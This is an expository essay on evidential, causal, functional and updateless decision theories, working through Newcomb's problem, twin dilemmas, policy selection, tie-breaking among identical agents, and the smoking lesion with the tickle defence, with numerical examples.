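# How evidential and updateless decision theories reason about an agent's own choices

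## Background: expected utility, Newcomb's problem and three meanings of "if I did this"

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the choice. The usual advice is to consider how well things would go if she took each option, and then take the one with the best prospects. Gibbard and Harper (1981) begin *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* from this idea, describing a person who weighs a major decision by asking what would happen if she performed each act open to her. This can be hard to answer because her act may be evidence of facts she cannot control, either because those facts helped cause the act or because someone foresaw it. Theorists disagree about whether she should imagine those facts as different when she imagines acting otherwise.

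The dispute involves four theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by the utility the agent can expect given that she takes them. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an option would bring about and holds fixed whatever the agent cannot influence. Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer relative of CDT, has the agent suppose that her decision procedure has a certain output wherever anyone or anything computes it. Updateless decision theory (UDT) has the agent use her initial beliefs to choose a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and keep to that rule whatever she observes.

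### Acts, states and outcomes

Acts are the things the agent can do. States are ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual. An act and a state together determine an outcome. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome; in the money examples below, a dollar is worth one unit. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

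The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and equally wasted if he is going to fail, so he should not study. Not studying *dominates* studying, meaning that it does better in every state. The argument is bad because studying makes passing more likely. One repair is to weight each state by its conditional probability given the act. The probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A), and it is undefined when P(A) is zero.

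A chapter of lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives numbers for the student's case. Passing is worth 1 after studying and 5 after an idle, enjoyable week, while failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 after the idle week. If the chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

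However, conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. An act can likewise be evidence for a state of the world that it doesn't cause, and then it matters a good deal whether the agent weights that state by its probability given the act.

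### EDT and CDT in one notation

To set the two theories side by side, split each state in two. Let K stand for the factors that the act cannot influence, which include everything already past, and C for the factors that it can. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used this split around 1980 to formulate CDT. More recently Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, and Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, have used it to write both theories as formulas that differ in a single term. With u(K, C, A) for the utility of the outcome, and Σ for "add up over all the possibilities", they are:

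EDT: V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) × Σ_C P(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A)

Both theories use the same inner sum, which weights the value of each result by how likely the act is to lead to C, given background K. They differ in the outer weights. EDT weights each K by its probability given the act, so the weight can change from one act to the next. CDT uses K's unconditional probability, which is the same for every act. The student's passing or failing belongs to C, so the theories agree in this case unless his decision to study is also a sign of something in K, such as a talent he already has.

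Defenders of CDT removed the conditional weight because they thought it rewards what the philosopher David Lewis called managing the news, which means acting to get good news about things one does not control. Their versions of CDT differ. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested that the agent weight each state by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, this state would obtain", and Gibbard and Harper developed this idea. Lewis's own version uses Ks that describe how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold. They all give the same advice in Newcomb's problem, which made the dispute famous.

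### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised this problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor has already examined her and predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both. The agent knows all of this, including that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

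| | She takes only the opaque box | She takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | $0 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out several conditions that discussions often leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, but nothing she thinks then can change their contents. She plays once and cares only about her own winnings. The predictor's accuracy also holds separately for people who take one box and for people who take two. Some such condition is needed because, if 99 in 100 people took one box, a predictor that always guessed "one box" would be right 99% of the time, but taking both boxes would be no sign that one was empty.

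Here K has two values, full and empty, and there is no C to consider, since the act and the contents of the box settle the winnings between them. The EDT calculation is:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends taking one box. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more at every value of p, so CDT recommends it.

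The probability p that the agent should assign to the box being full depends on how likely she thinks she is to take one box. Gallow works this out for a predictor that is 51% reliable, and the same steps apply at 99%. If b is her probability of taking both boxes, then p = 0.99 × (1 − b) + 0.01 × b, or 0.99 − 0.98b. By the CDT formula, one box is worth $990,000 − $980,000b, and two boxes are worth $991,000 − $980,000b. Plotted against b, these are parallel lines that slope down, with the two-box line always $1,000 higher. An agent who follows CDT compares the lines at her actual value of b. An agent who follows EDT compares the one-box line at b = 0, where it is $990,000, with the two-box line at b = 1, where it is $11,000.

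The conflict arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) calculated that, with these sums, EDT favours taking one box if the predictor's reliability, averaged over the two acts, is above 0.5005. The threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate about the problem without a consensus.

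### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A second problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem but no predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, who cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations.

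The payoffs are those in the table above, with "cooperate" in place of "take one box" and "the twin cooperates" in place of "opaque box full". Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. A prisoner cannot affect whether she gets the million, which depends on a process whose result is a good guide to her own choice. That process is the prediction in Newcomb's problem and the other prisoner's deliberation in the dilemma. Lewis adds that a good way to predict someone is to put a replica of her in a replica of her predicament and watch what the replica does, and a twin in the next room is such a replica. The prediction could come before, during or after the choice, provided that the agent cannot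 affect it.

So the twin's choice belongs to K. If the agent is certain that she and her twin will choose alike, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 under EDT and defecting is worth $1,000. If she thinks a match is 99% likely, the values are $990,000 and $11,000, as with the boxes. Under CDT, defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating, however likely the twin is to cooperate.

### Learning, intervening, and supposing an output

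Both theories tell the agent to consider what would be true if she did A, but "if she did A" means something different in each, and FDT gives it a third meaning. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows the differences as three operations on one diagram of Newcomb's problem. In the diagram, arrows run from the agent's decision rule to her act and, through the predictor's study of her, to the prediction. The act and the prediction together determine what she wins.

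EDT uses the *learning* reading, in which "if I did A" means "given that I do A". The agent adds the act to what she knows and treats it as evidence about everything else. She infers what sort of decision rule she has from the act, what the predictor foresaw from the rule, and what is in the box from the prediction. Her estimate of the contents therefore varies with the act, but she takes the predictor to be right with 99% probability whichever act she considers.

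On the *intervention* reading, which CDT uses, she imagines her act being set from outside, with no change to anything that led up to it. This is usually written do(A). In the diagram, it removes the arrow from her rule to her act, so the act no longer carries information about the rule or the prediction. The probability that the box is full stays at p whichever act she imagines, while the predictor's accuracy can change. If she is nearly sure that the box is full and imagines taking both boxes, she is imagining a case in which the predictor probably made a mistake.

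FDT uses the *output* reading. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the agent as considering which output of her decision function would give the best outcome, whereas in the other theories she considers physical actions. She supposes that the procedure she is now running outputs "one box", and lets everything that depends on that output change with it. This includes both her act and the prediction, since an accurate predictor has worked out what the procedure will do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore get $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same values that EDT gives. The procedure itself, the predictor's skill and the $1,000 in the transparent box stay fixed. The agent asks what would follow if this same procedure reached another conclusion, not what would follow if she reasoned by some other method. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that,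 in the formulas above, the output reading keeps the CDT equation but redraws the line between K and C so that the prediction is on the influenced side. A separate difficulty is how to suppose that a fixed procedure has an output it does not in fact have.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes the average utility among people who in fact do A from the average if an outside intervention made everyone do A. Suppose 200 people face Newcomb's problem, and without intervention 100 would take one box and 100 would take both. With a 99% reliable predictor, 99 of the one-boxers and one of the two-boxers find a full box. The one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000, which are the figures for learning. Now suppose someone intervenes after the predictor has left and makes all 200 take one box. Exactly 100 boxes are full, so the average is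 $500,000. If everyone were made to take both, it would be $501,000. MacDermott and colleagues note that the predictor must not foresee the intervention, because it would then have filled the boxes to match.

| "If I did A" means | Chance that the opaque box is full | Chance that the predictor was right | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I learn that I do A | 99% with one box, 1% with two | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
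| Something makes me do A | 50% with either act | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| My procedure outputs A | 99% with one box, 1% with two | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The nearest physical counterpart to the output reading is to give all the players a one-boxing rule before the predictor reaches them. The predictor would then fill 198 of the 200 boxes. This counterpart is inadequate for the twins, because reprogramming one twin leaves the other as she was, whereas supposing that their shared procedure outputs "cooperate" means supposing that both cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues therefore distinguish an intervention on the physical agent from an intervention on the function that she and her twin both compute.

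In many everyday choices the three readings give the same number. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that they must agree whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the procedure behind it. The readings can also split differently than they do in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Learning that one smokes then raises the probability that one has the lesion, and so the probability of cancer. But the lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision, so the output reading leaves the chance of cancer unchanged, as an intervention does.

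## What an agent chooses between: acts, decisions, outputs and policies

The formulas for EDT and CDT rank whatever options one supplies. In Newcomb's problem nobody disputes what the options are, because the agent can only take one box or both. In other problems this is less clear, and two agents with the same beliefs, desires and decision theory can reach opposite verdicts if they compare different sets of options.

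The list of options needs some limit. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that one can assign an expected utility to any proposition, including the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That would be better news than anything an agent could do this afternoon, but it makes no sense to tell her to bring it about. An evidential theory that recommended whichever proposition is most welcome would amount to wishful thinking. EDT ranks only her options, so its recommendations depend on what counts as an option.

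### Functions and propositions

The two standard answers come from Leonard Savage (1954) and Richard Jeffrey (1965). *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) compares them using a walker who finds a shrub and cannot tell whether it bears blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. For Savage, an option is a function from states to outcomes. Eating a berry is the function that yields a pleasant snack if the berry is a blueberry and poisoning if it is a tutsan berry. The walker must control which function applies, but she need not control the state. The option includes no fact about the shrub, since the function covers both possibilities.

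One drawback is that Savage's theory needs every function from states to outcomes to count as an act. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions the bizarre example of an act that yields nuclear war if it rains. The theory also takes the probability of each outcome under each act as an input, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, observe that Newcomb's problem doesn't settle what this input should be. Savage's formula returns EDT's answer if the probabilities are conditional on the act, and CDT's if they are the probabilities under an intervention.

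Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions. An option is a proposition the agent can make true, such as "I eat a berry from this shrub". The agent is then part of the world she reasons about, and she can ask how likely a state is given her act, as the EDT formula requires. But she must also have probabilities for her own acts. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that nobody can make sense of such probabilities. Others, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, reply that these probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

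A true description of an act can still be the wrong way to state an option. If the shrub is a blueberry bush, the walker can make it true that she eats a blueberry. Given that she eats a blueberry, the chance of poisoning is about zero, so this option looks excellent even if she is almost sure the berries are tutsans. CDT does no better here than EDT, because supposing that she eats a blueberry already removes the danger. A description can also leave out too much. Schwarz imagines someone who will be rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose. She sensibly intends to keep them open, so if they close it will probably be by accident, and "I close my eyes" gets a high expected utility even though she cannot choose to close them by accident.

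Schwarz considers a rule that would exclude "I eat a blueberry". Under this rule, a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by making a decision. The rule fits the standard models of deliberation, but it is strict, because an agent who decides to raise her arm can't be quite certain that the arm will go up.

### Decisions

One response is to treat an agent's options as decisions, which happen in the agent's mind, rather than as outward acts. Hedden describes Jane, a hiker who reaches a raging creek. She can in fact ford it, which would be better than walking upstream or turning back, but she seriously doubts that she can. Suppose getting across is worth 10, walking upstream is worth 6, a failed attempt is worth −20, and she gives herself a 70% chance of success. "I ford the creek" entails that she gets across, so the chance of failure drops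 out of the calculation and the option's expected utility is 10, higher than that of walking upstream. "I decide to ford the creek" leaves open whether she succeeds, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, lower than that of walking upstream.

Hedden wants an account of options on which an agent can take each of her options, believes that she can, and has the same options as anyone with the same beliefs and desires. He proposes that her options are the decisions she can make at that moment. The strength of the current then affects the outcomes of her decisions. Hedden draws on Michael Bratman's view that a person can decide to do anything unless she believes that she would not do it even if she decided to. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers an agent a large sum for deciding now to drink an unpleasant toxin later, and pays whether or not she drinks it. On Bratman's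 view, an agent who expects to change her mind once she has earned the money cannot decide to drink the toxin.

Schwarz says that Hedden wrongly attributes the defeated definition, on which anything the agent is able to do is an option, to Jeffrey and David Lewis. He seems right, at least about Jeffrey, who in one place described an option as a sentence the agent can be sure is true if she wishes it to be. Fording is not an option for Jane on that description, because she cannot be sure she will do it.

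There are also objections to treating decisions as an agent's options. A marksman has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different ways of holding a rifle, but Schwarz doubts that the marksman has a separate decision for each one under a description he would recognise. If a demon stands ready to stop an agent from making a particular decision, whether she can make it depends on something outside her beliefs and desires. Schwarz proposes a model of the agent with a set of bare option propositions, one for each decision she can make, that do not describe those decisions. The problems that follow require only that whatever represents an option exclude facts the agent is unsure of.

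### One output or a whole policy

FDT and UDT add two more candidates for what an agent chooses. She can choose her decision procedure's output on the input she has just received, or a policy, which specifies the procedure's output on every input she might receive. Wei Dai, who invented UDT, began with single outputs and moved to policies because of the following case.

Someone copies an agent and gives each copy a number, 1 or 2. Each copy learns her own number and must choose A or B without communicating. If the copies choose differently, each gets $10. If they choose alike, neither gets anything. Here is how copy 1 might state one of her options on each account:

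| Kind of option | Copy 1's statement of it | What she must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's function | "$10 if copy 2 chooses B, nothing if copy 2 chooses A" | Which function applies | Copy 2's choice |
| Jeffrey's proposition | "I choose A" | Whether she chooses A | Copy 2's choice |
| Decision | "I decide to choose A" | Her decision | Whether she carries it out, and copy 2's choice |
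| Output | "Our procedure returns A on input 1" | The result for input 1, wherever anything computes it | The result for input 2 |
| Policy | "Our procedure returns A on input 1 and B on input 2" | The result for every input | Which input she receives |

Call the shared procedure S, so that S(1) is its output on input 1. UDT 1.0, the original version, chooses outputs one at a time. UDT 1.1 chooses a policy. With E for expected utility by the agent's prior beliefs, the rules are:

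UDT 1.0: on input x, return the output y with the highest E(utility | S(x) = y)

UDT 1.1: find the policy π with the highest E(utility | S = π), then return π(x)

On input 1, UDT 1.0 has to estimate what S(2) would be if S(1) were A. If the answer is A, because the copies think alike, then by the same reasoning S(2) would be B if S(1) were B. Both outputs are then worth nothing, so the procedure has no way to win. If the answer is instead B, then by symmetry S(2) would be A if S(1) were B, and both outputs are worth $10. Since the outputs tie, the procedure uses some tie-breaking rule and returns, say, A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning, reaches the same tie and also returns A, so they get nothing.

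UDT 1.1 sets the input aside at first and compares all four policies:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Suppose the procedure always breaks ties by taking the first policy in alphabetical order, which is A on input 1 and B on input 2. Each copy looks at her number only after this choice. Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both are paid.

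UDT 1.0 can solve this problem if it starts with suitable beliefs. If copy 1 already expects copy 2 to choose B regardless of what copy 1 chooses, and copy 2 already expects copy 1 to choose A, then copy 1 does best by choosing A and copy 2 by choosing B. But UDT 1.0 does not produce those expectations itself, so whoever supplies them has solved the problem for the agent.

UDT 1.0 can choose badly even when there is no tie for the best policy. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenter simulates what the agent would have asked for had the coin landed the other way, and pays the requested amount only if the two answers match. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent expects that it would have asked for $10 on the other result. Asking for $20 would then get it nothing, so it asks for $10.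 It reasons the same way on heads and on tails, so its expectation is correct. It would get more by asking for $20 on both results, but changing only one of the two outputs would get it nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent compares pairs of outputs, one for each result, and so always asks for $20.

Hedden's account of options raises the question of how a policy can be an option. He holds that an agent's options belong to her as she is at one moment, so he denies that a sequence of acts over time can be rationally assessed. *What Are Our Options?*, by contrast, allows sets of actions as options, provided the agent can secure them at the time. Copy 1 does not seem to meet even this standard, since she can't make copy 2 press anything. Her claim to be choosing for both depends on the two copies running the same procedure, so that when she works out the best table of outputs, copy 2 works out the same table.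 If copy 2 runs a different procedure, or runs the same one but breaks ties differently, copy 1 has chosen a policy only for herself.

### A thousand numbered volunteers

The tie-breaking habit matters more in a case from November 2026. In the LessWrong post *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) imagines 1,000 agents who share one deterministic procedure and cannot communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1 million. Volunteers never receive anything. If the agents all have the same observations, they must all act alike, so nobody should volunteer, because each would lose $1 instead of nothing.

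If each agent now has a serial number from 1 to 1,000 and the payoffs stay the same, a policy can treat the numbers differently. If a policy sends k agents to volunteer, with k at least 1, the group receives $1,000,000 × (1,000 − k) − $k. This is highest at k = 1, when an agent who does not yet know her number can expect $998,999.999. A thousand policies do this well, one for each possible volunteer, and FDT as originally set out does not say how to choose among them. As loops explains, the agents still succeed if the procedure they share includes a tie-breaking rule that ignores an agent's own serial number. They then all select the same volunteer, who pays $1, and the other 999 receive $1,000,000 each.

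Changing only the tie-breaking rule spoils this. If each agent favours a policy on which someone else volunteers, nobody does and they all get nothing. If each instead picks one of the 1,000 policies independently and at random, she has a 1/1,000 chance of picking the one on which she volunteers. The chance that nobody volunteers is then 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, and the average payoff falls to roughly $631,000. The agents would do better, averaging about $992,000, if they all volunteered at random with the same well-chosen probability, about 0.7%. So the rule for ties makes a large difference to what the theory achieves, although an account of expected utility doesn't specify one. One commenter on the case, Gurkenglas, asks whether a good decision theory needs to be able to break ties in a particular direction when it could toss a coin instead. In this case, agents who all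 settle on the same policy average about $7,000 more than agents who volunteer at random with the 0.7% probability.

Choosing outputs one at a time does not lead anyone to volunteer. For an agent who knows that her number is 7 and cares only about her own money, volunteering loses $1 whatever the others do, while not volunteering yields at least $0. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend not volunteering. The version of FDT that chooses single actions is harder to interpret, but Loops tentatively suggests that it treats agents with different numbers as independent and makes the same recommendation as CDT.

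In Wei Dai's case, both copies profit from the policy they follow, but here the selected volunteer knows that she is the one who loses. She pays because she rates policies by the beliefs she had before she saw her number, which is a commitment beyond treating policies as options. Loops concludes that the theory is indifferent to fairness, since it counts only the total across the numbers an agent might have had. It also concludes that an agent who already knows her number would not want to adopt the theory if she could see that its tie-breaking rule picked her.

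### Actions and policies as evidence over time

An agent who acts repeatedly must decide how much of her own future behaviour to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues found that EDT extends to such problems in two ways. In their set-up the agent takes an action a, receives a *percept* e, meaning an observation that carries some utility u(e), and then acts again until a fixed lifetime ends. Let h be the history so far, μ her model of the world, including herself, and π a policy for acting after any history. The two values are:

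Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a, and π from the next step on) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

In each formula, V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing to follow π after that percept, and it is zero once the lifetime is over. In both theories the agent follows a policy that picks the highest-valued action after every history. The action-evidential agent predicts the next percept by conditioning on the history h and the act she is considering. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on everything she would do afterwards. Neither is updateless, because both condition on h.

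Everitt and colleagues give an example of a disagreement involving the toxoplasmosis parasite, which in their story attracts its hosts to cats and makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but carriers do it more often. Before any kitten appears, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. In their account, the policy-evidential agent notes at the outset that she would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent gets that evidence only if a kitten appears, so she pays the doctor.

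The following numbers produce this result. Suppose that the agent's beliefs about herself match the behaviour of 200 people who skip the doctor:

| | Meet a kitten and pet it | Meet a kitten and leave it | Meet no kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 carriers | 64 | 16 | 20 |
| 100 healthy people | 4 | 16 | 80 |

An untreated parasite is worth −10, petting a kitten is worth 1, and seeing the doctor is worth −3, with nothing further gained or lost. An agent who meets a kitten and leaves it alone has a 16 in 32 chance of being a carrier, so her expected value is −5. Petting it would give about −8.4, so on either theory she leaves it alone. If she meets no kitten, her chance of being a carrier is 20 in 100, and her expected value is −2. The action-evidential agent expects to meet a kitten half the time, so she values skipping the doctor at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−2) = −3.5 and chooses to see the doctor.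 The policy-evidential agent first excludes the 68 people who pet kittens, because they do not fit her policy. Of the remaining 132, only 32 meet a kitten, so she values skipping the doctor at (32/132) × (−5) + (100/132) × (−2), or about −2.7, and chooses to skip the visit.

The verdicts reverse with other numbers. Suppose half of each group meet a kitten, and 80% of carriers and 20% of healthy people pet it, as before. Skipping the doctor is again worth −3.5 to the action-evidential agent, but it is now worth −4 to the policy-evidential agent, so at a fee of 3.75 only the policy-evidential agent pays. Her intention to leave kittens alone is still good news about the parasite, but conditioning on it also makes her less likely to meet a kitten and show restraint, which would be even better news. The theories do disagree, but we can't predict which agent will see the doctor from the story about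 good news alone.

Conditioning on a policy might seem to let an agent secure good weather by planning. If she planned to do something wildly out of character whenever it rained, rainy histories that fit her plan would be very improbable. Everitt and colleagues reply that most such plans fail the requirement that she pick the best action after every history. Once it was raining, the odd behaviour would usually not be worth doing, so it could not be part of her policy.

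CDT has only one extension of this kind. Intervening on a later act gives no information about the present, so the agent's next prediction is the same whether she imagines setting one act or all of them. Everitt and colleagues prove this and show that a CDT agent can still plan ahead by committing herself in advance. In their variant of Newcomb's problem, she can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. She signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction, because signing can still affect it. An evidential agent of either kind doesn't buy the contract, because she expects to take one box anyway.

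### The embedded best response

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) had to choose between these extensions when designing an idealised learning agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible *universes*, each describing how the agent and its surroundings behave. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the universes in which it was likely to take that action. When it plays against a twin, considering cooperation therefore shifts weight towards universes in which the twin cooperates too.

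Let ρ be the agent's prediction after averaging over the universes. The *embedded best response* is the policy π with the highest expected reward when π supplies the actions and ρ supplies the percepts, so that each step has probability

π(a | h) × ρ(e | h, a).

This agent searches over whole policies, but it conditions the probability of e only on the history and the current action. Its plans for later steps affect the rewards it expects at those steps, but they are not evidence about what it will see now. The definition also requires ρ to give every history positive probability, because the agent cannot condition on an action it is sure it will never take.

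Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to an intervention: it allows cooperation in cases where CDT does not, and it suits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. In a footnote, they set aside policy-evidential theory and FDT because these are hard to formalise in their setting and not closely related to those models. These reasons are practical, and they leave open whether an agent that could condition on its policy should do so. Conditioning only on actions is a disadvantage in cases like Wei Dai's. An agent that conditions only on its number and its own action can choose well if it has already learned how the other copy responds to the other number, but it does not work out the two outputs together.

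## How evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about the past

To apply EDT, an agent needs a probability for each background state K given each option A. In Newcomb's problem these probabilities follow from the predictor's stipulated accuracy. In other problems she must estimate them from what she knows, which usually includes a good deal about herself. Whether EDT recommends something strange often depends on how much of that self-knowledge she uses.

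### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same stakes as in Newcomb's problem, so smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and survival is worth 1,000,000. The chance of surviving is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it. The agent cannot observe whether she has it. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers have the lesion, and that she knows nothing else that bears on her own case.

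Given that she smokes, her chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206. Given that she abstains, it is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794. The EDT values are:

Smoking: 0.206 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 207,000

Abstaining: 0.794 × 1,000,000 = 794,000

So EDT recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, since her chance of having the lesion is the same whatever she does and smoking adds 1,000.

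Yudkowsky and Soares would take one box in Newcomb's problem, but in the smoking lesion problem they agree with CDT that one should smoke. One reason to smoke is that a rule of abstaining saves nobody. If 200 people, half of them with the lesion, all abstain, 1 of the 100 with the lesion survives, along with 99 of the others, and the average payoff is 500,000. If they all smoke, just as many survive and the average is 501,000. By contrast, if people in Newcomb's problem adopt a rule of one-boxing before the prediction, the predictor fills nearly all the boxes.

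### Population figures and the agent's own evidence

But EDT need not recommend abstaining. The figures of 80% and 20% describe a population, whereas the agent should condition on her act together with everything else she knows. Dohrn's *Egan and Agents* discusses an argument for this by the philosopher Huw Price. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A bodily state that precedes migraines also makes people eat chocolate, though chocolate does not cause migraines. People who abstain are less often in that state, but many of them abstain because they don't much want chocolate. Coco would abstain to avoid bad news about migraines. Price argues that Coco should therefore use the frequency of the state among people who abstain for that reason. Since Coco has no idea what that frequency is, he should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

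The smoking lesion allows the same point to be made with numbers. Suppose that the lesion affects smoking only by producing a craving. People with the craving smoke seven times in eight, whether or not they have the lesion, and people without it smoke one time in eight. This population then has the frequencies given above:

| | Crave and smoke | Crave and abstain | No craving, smoke | No craving, abstain |
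|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 people with the lesion | 630 | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| 800 people without it | 70 | 10 | 90 | 630 |

Of the 800 smokers, 640 have the lesion, and of the 800 abstainers, 160 have it. But among people with the craving, 630 of the 700 smokers and 90 of the 100 abstainers have the lesion, or 90% of each group. An agent who notices the craving in herself therefore has a 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108 chance of survival whether or not she smokes. EDT now gives 109,000 for smoking and 108,000 for abstaining, so she should smoke. The craving is strong evidence that she has the lesion, but it *screens off* the lesion from the act, meaning that once she knows she has the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

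At these stakes, EDT recommends smoking only if the screening is almost complete. Each percentage point by which abstaining lowers the probability of the lesion adds 9,800 to the expected value of abstaining, while giving up smoking subtracts only 1,000. If the agent's evidence leaves a difference of more than about 0.1 percentage points in the probability of the lesion between smokers and abstainers like her, EDT again recommends abstaining.

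Yudkowsky and Soares raise another doubt about the original story. If everyone in a population followed EDT and accepted the figures, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. For the figures to be accurate, the agent must live among people who decide in some other way, and she must not know this. They advise philosophers to abandon the problem. That seems a fair complaint about the story, but it does not settle what EDT should recommend to someone who does not know her own motives.

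### The tickle defence

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) describes an imaginary player in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in her left little finger if the million is in the box, and feels nothing otherwise. Her choice would then give her no further evidence about what is in the box. Players in the standard problem feel no such tickle, but in the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always provides a substitute. Theorists call this knowledge a *metatickle*.

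Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in symbols. Let C be the common cause, such as the lesion, and S the state the agent cares about, such as cancer. Let A be the act, and T a full description of her beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that C can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. Once these are fixed, C makes no difference to what she does:

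P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Independence runs in both directions. If C is no guide to the act given T, the act is no guide to C given T:

P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A)

The act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C, so:

P(S | T and A) = P(S | T)

Eells also assumes that the agent knows T, so these are the probabilities she should use. EDT then gives S the same weight under every option, as CDT does, so she smokes in the lesion problem and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

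The assumption about C excludes causes that affect how the agent reasons. Suppose a lesion didn't change people's desires but made them likely to miscalculate in favour of smoking. Smoking would then be evidence of the lesion even for someone who knew exactly what she wanted. Eells thought a rational agent would consider such influences too slight to matter, because her training and natural abilities would overwhelm them.

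Lewis objected to the assumption that the agent knows T. As Huttegger reports, Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with full self-knowledge cannot face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who fall short of this. Someone may be unable to tell how strong her desires are until she acts, so her act still gives her evidence about them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such an agent, who has one of two utility functions that assign different values to smoking. She uses her utility function in her calculations but cannot tell which of the two it is. Eells thought such cases were contrived.

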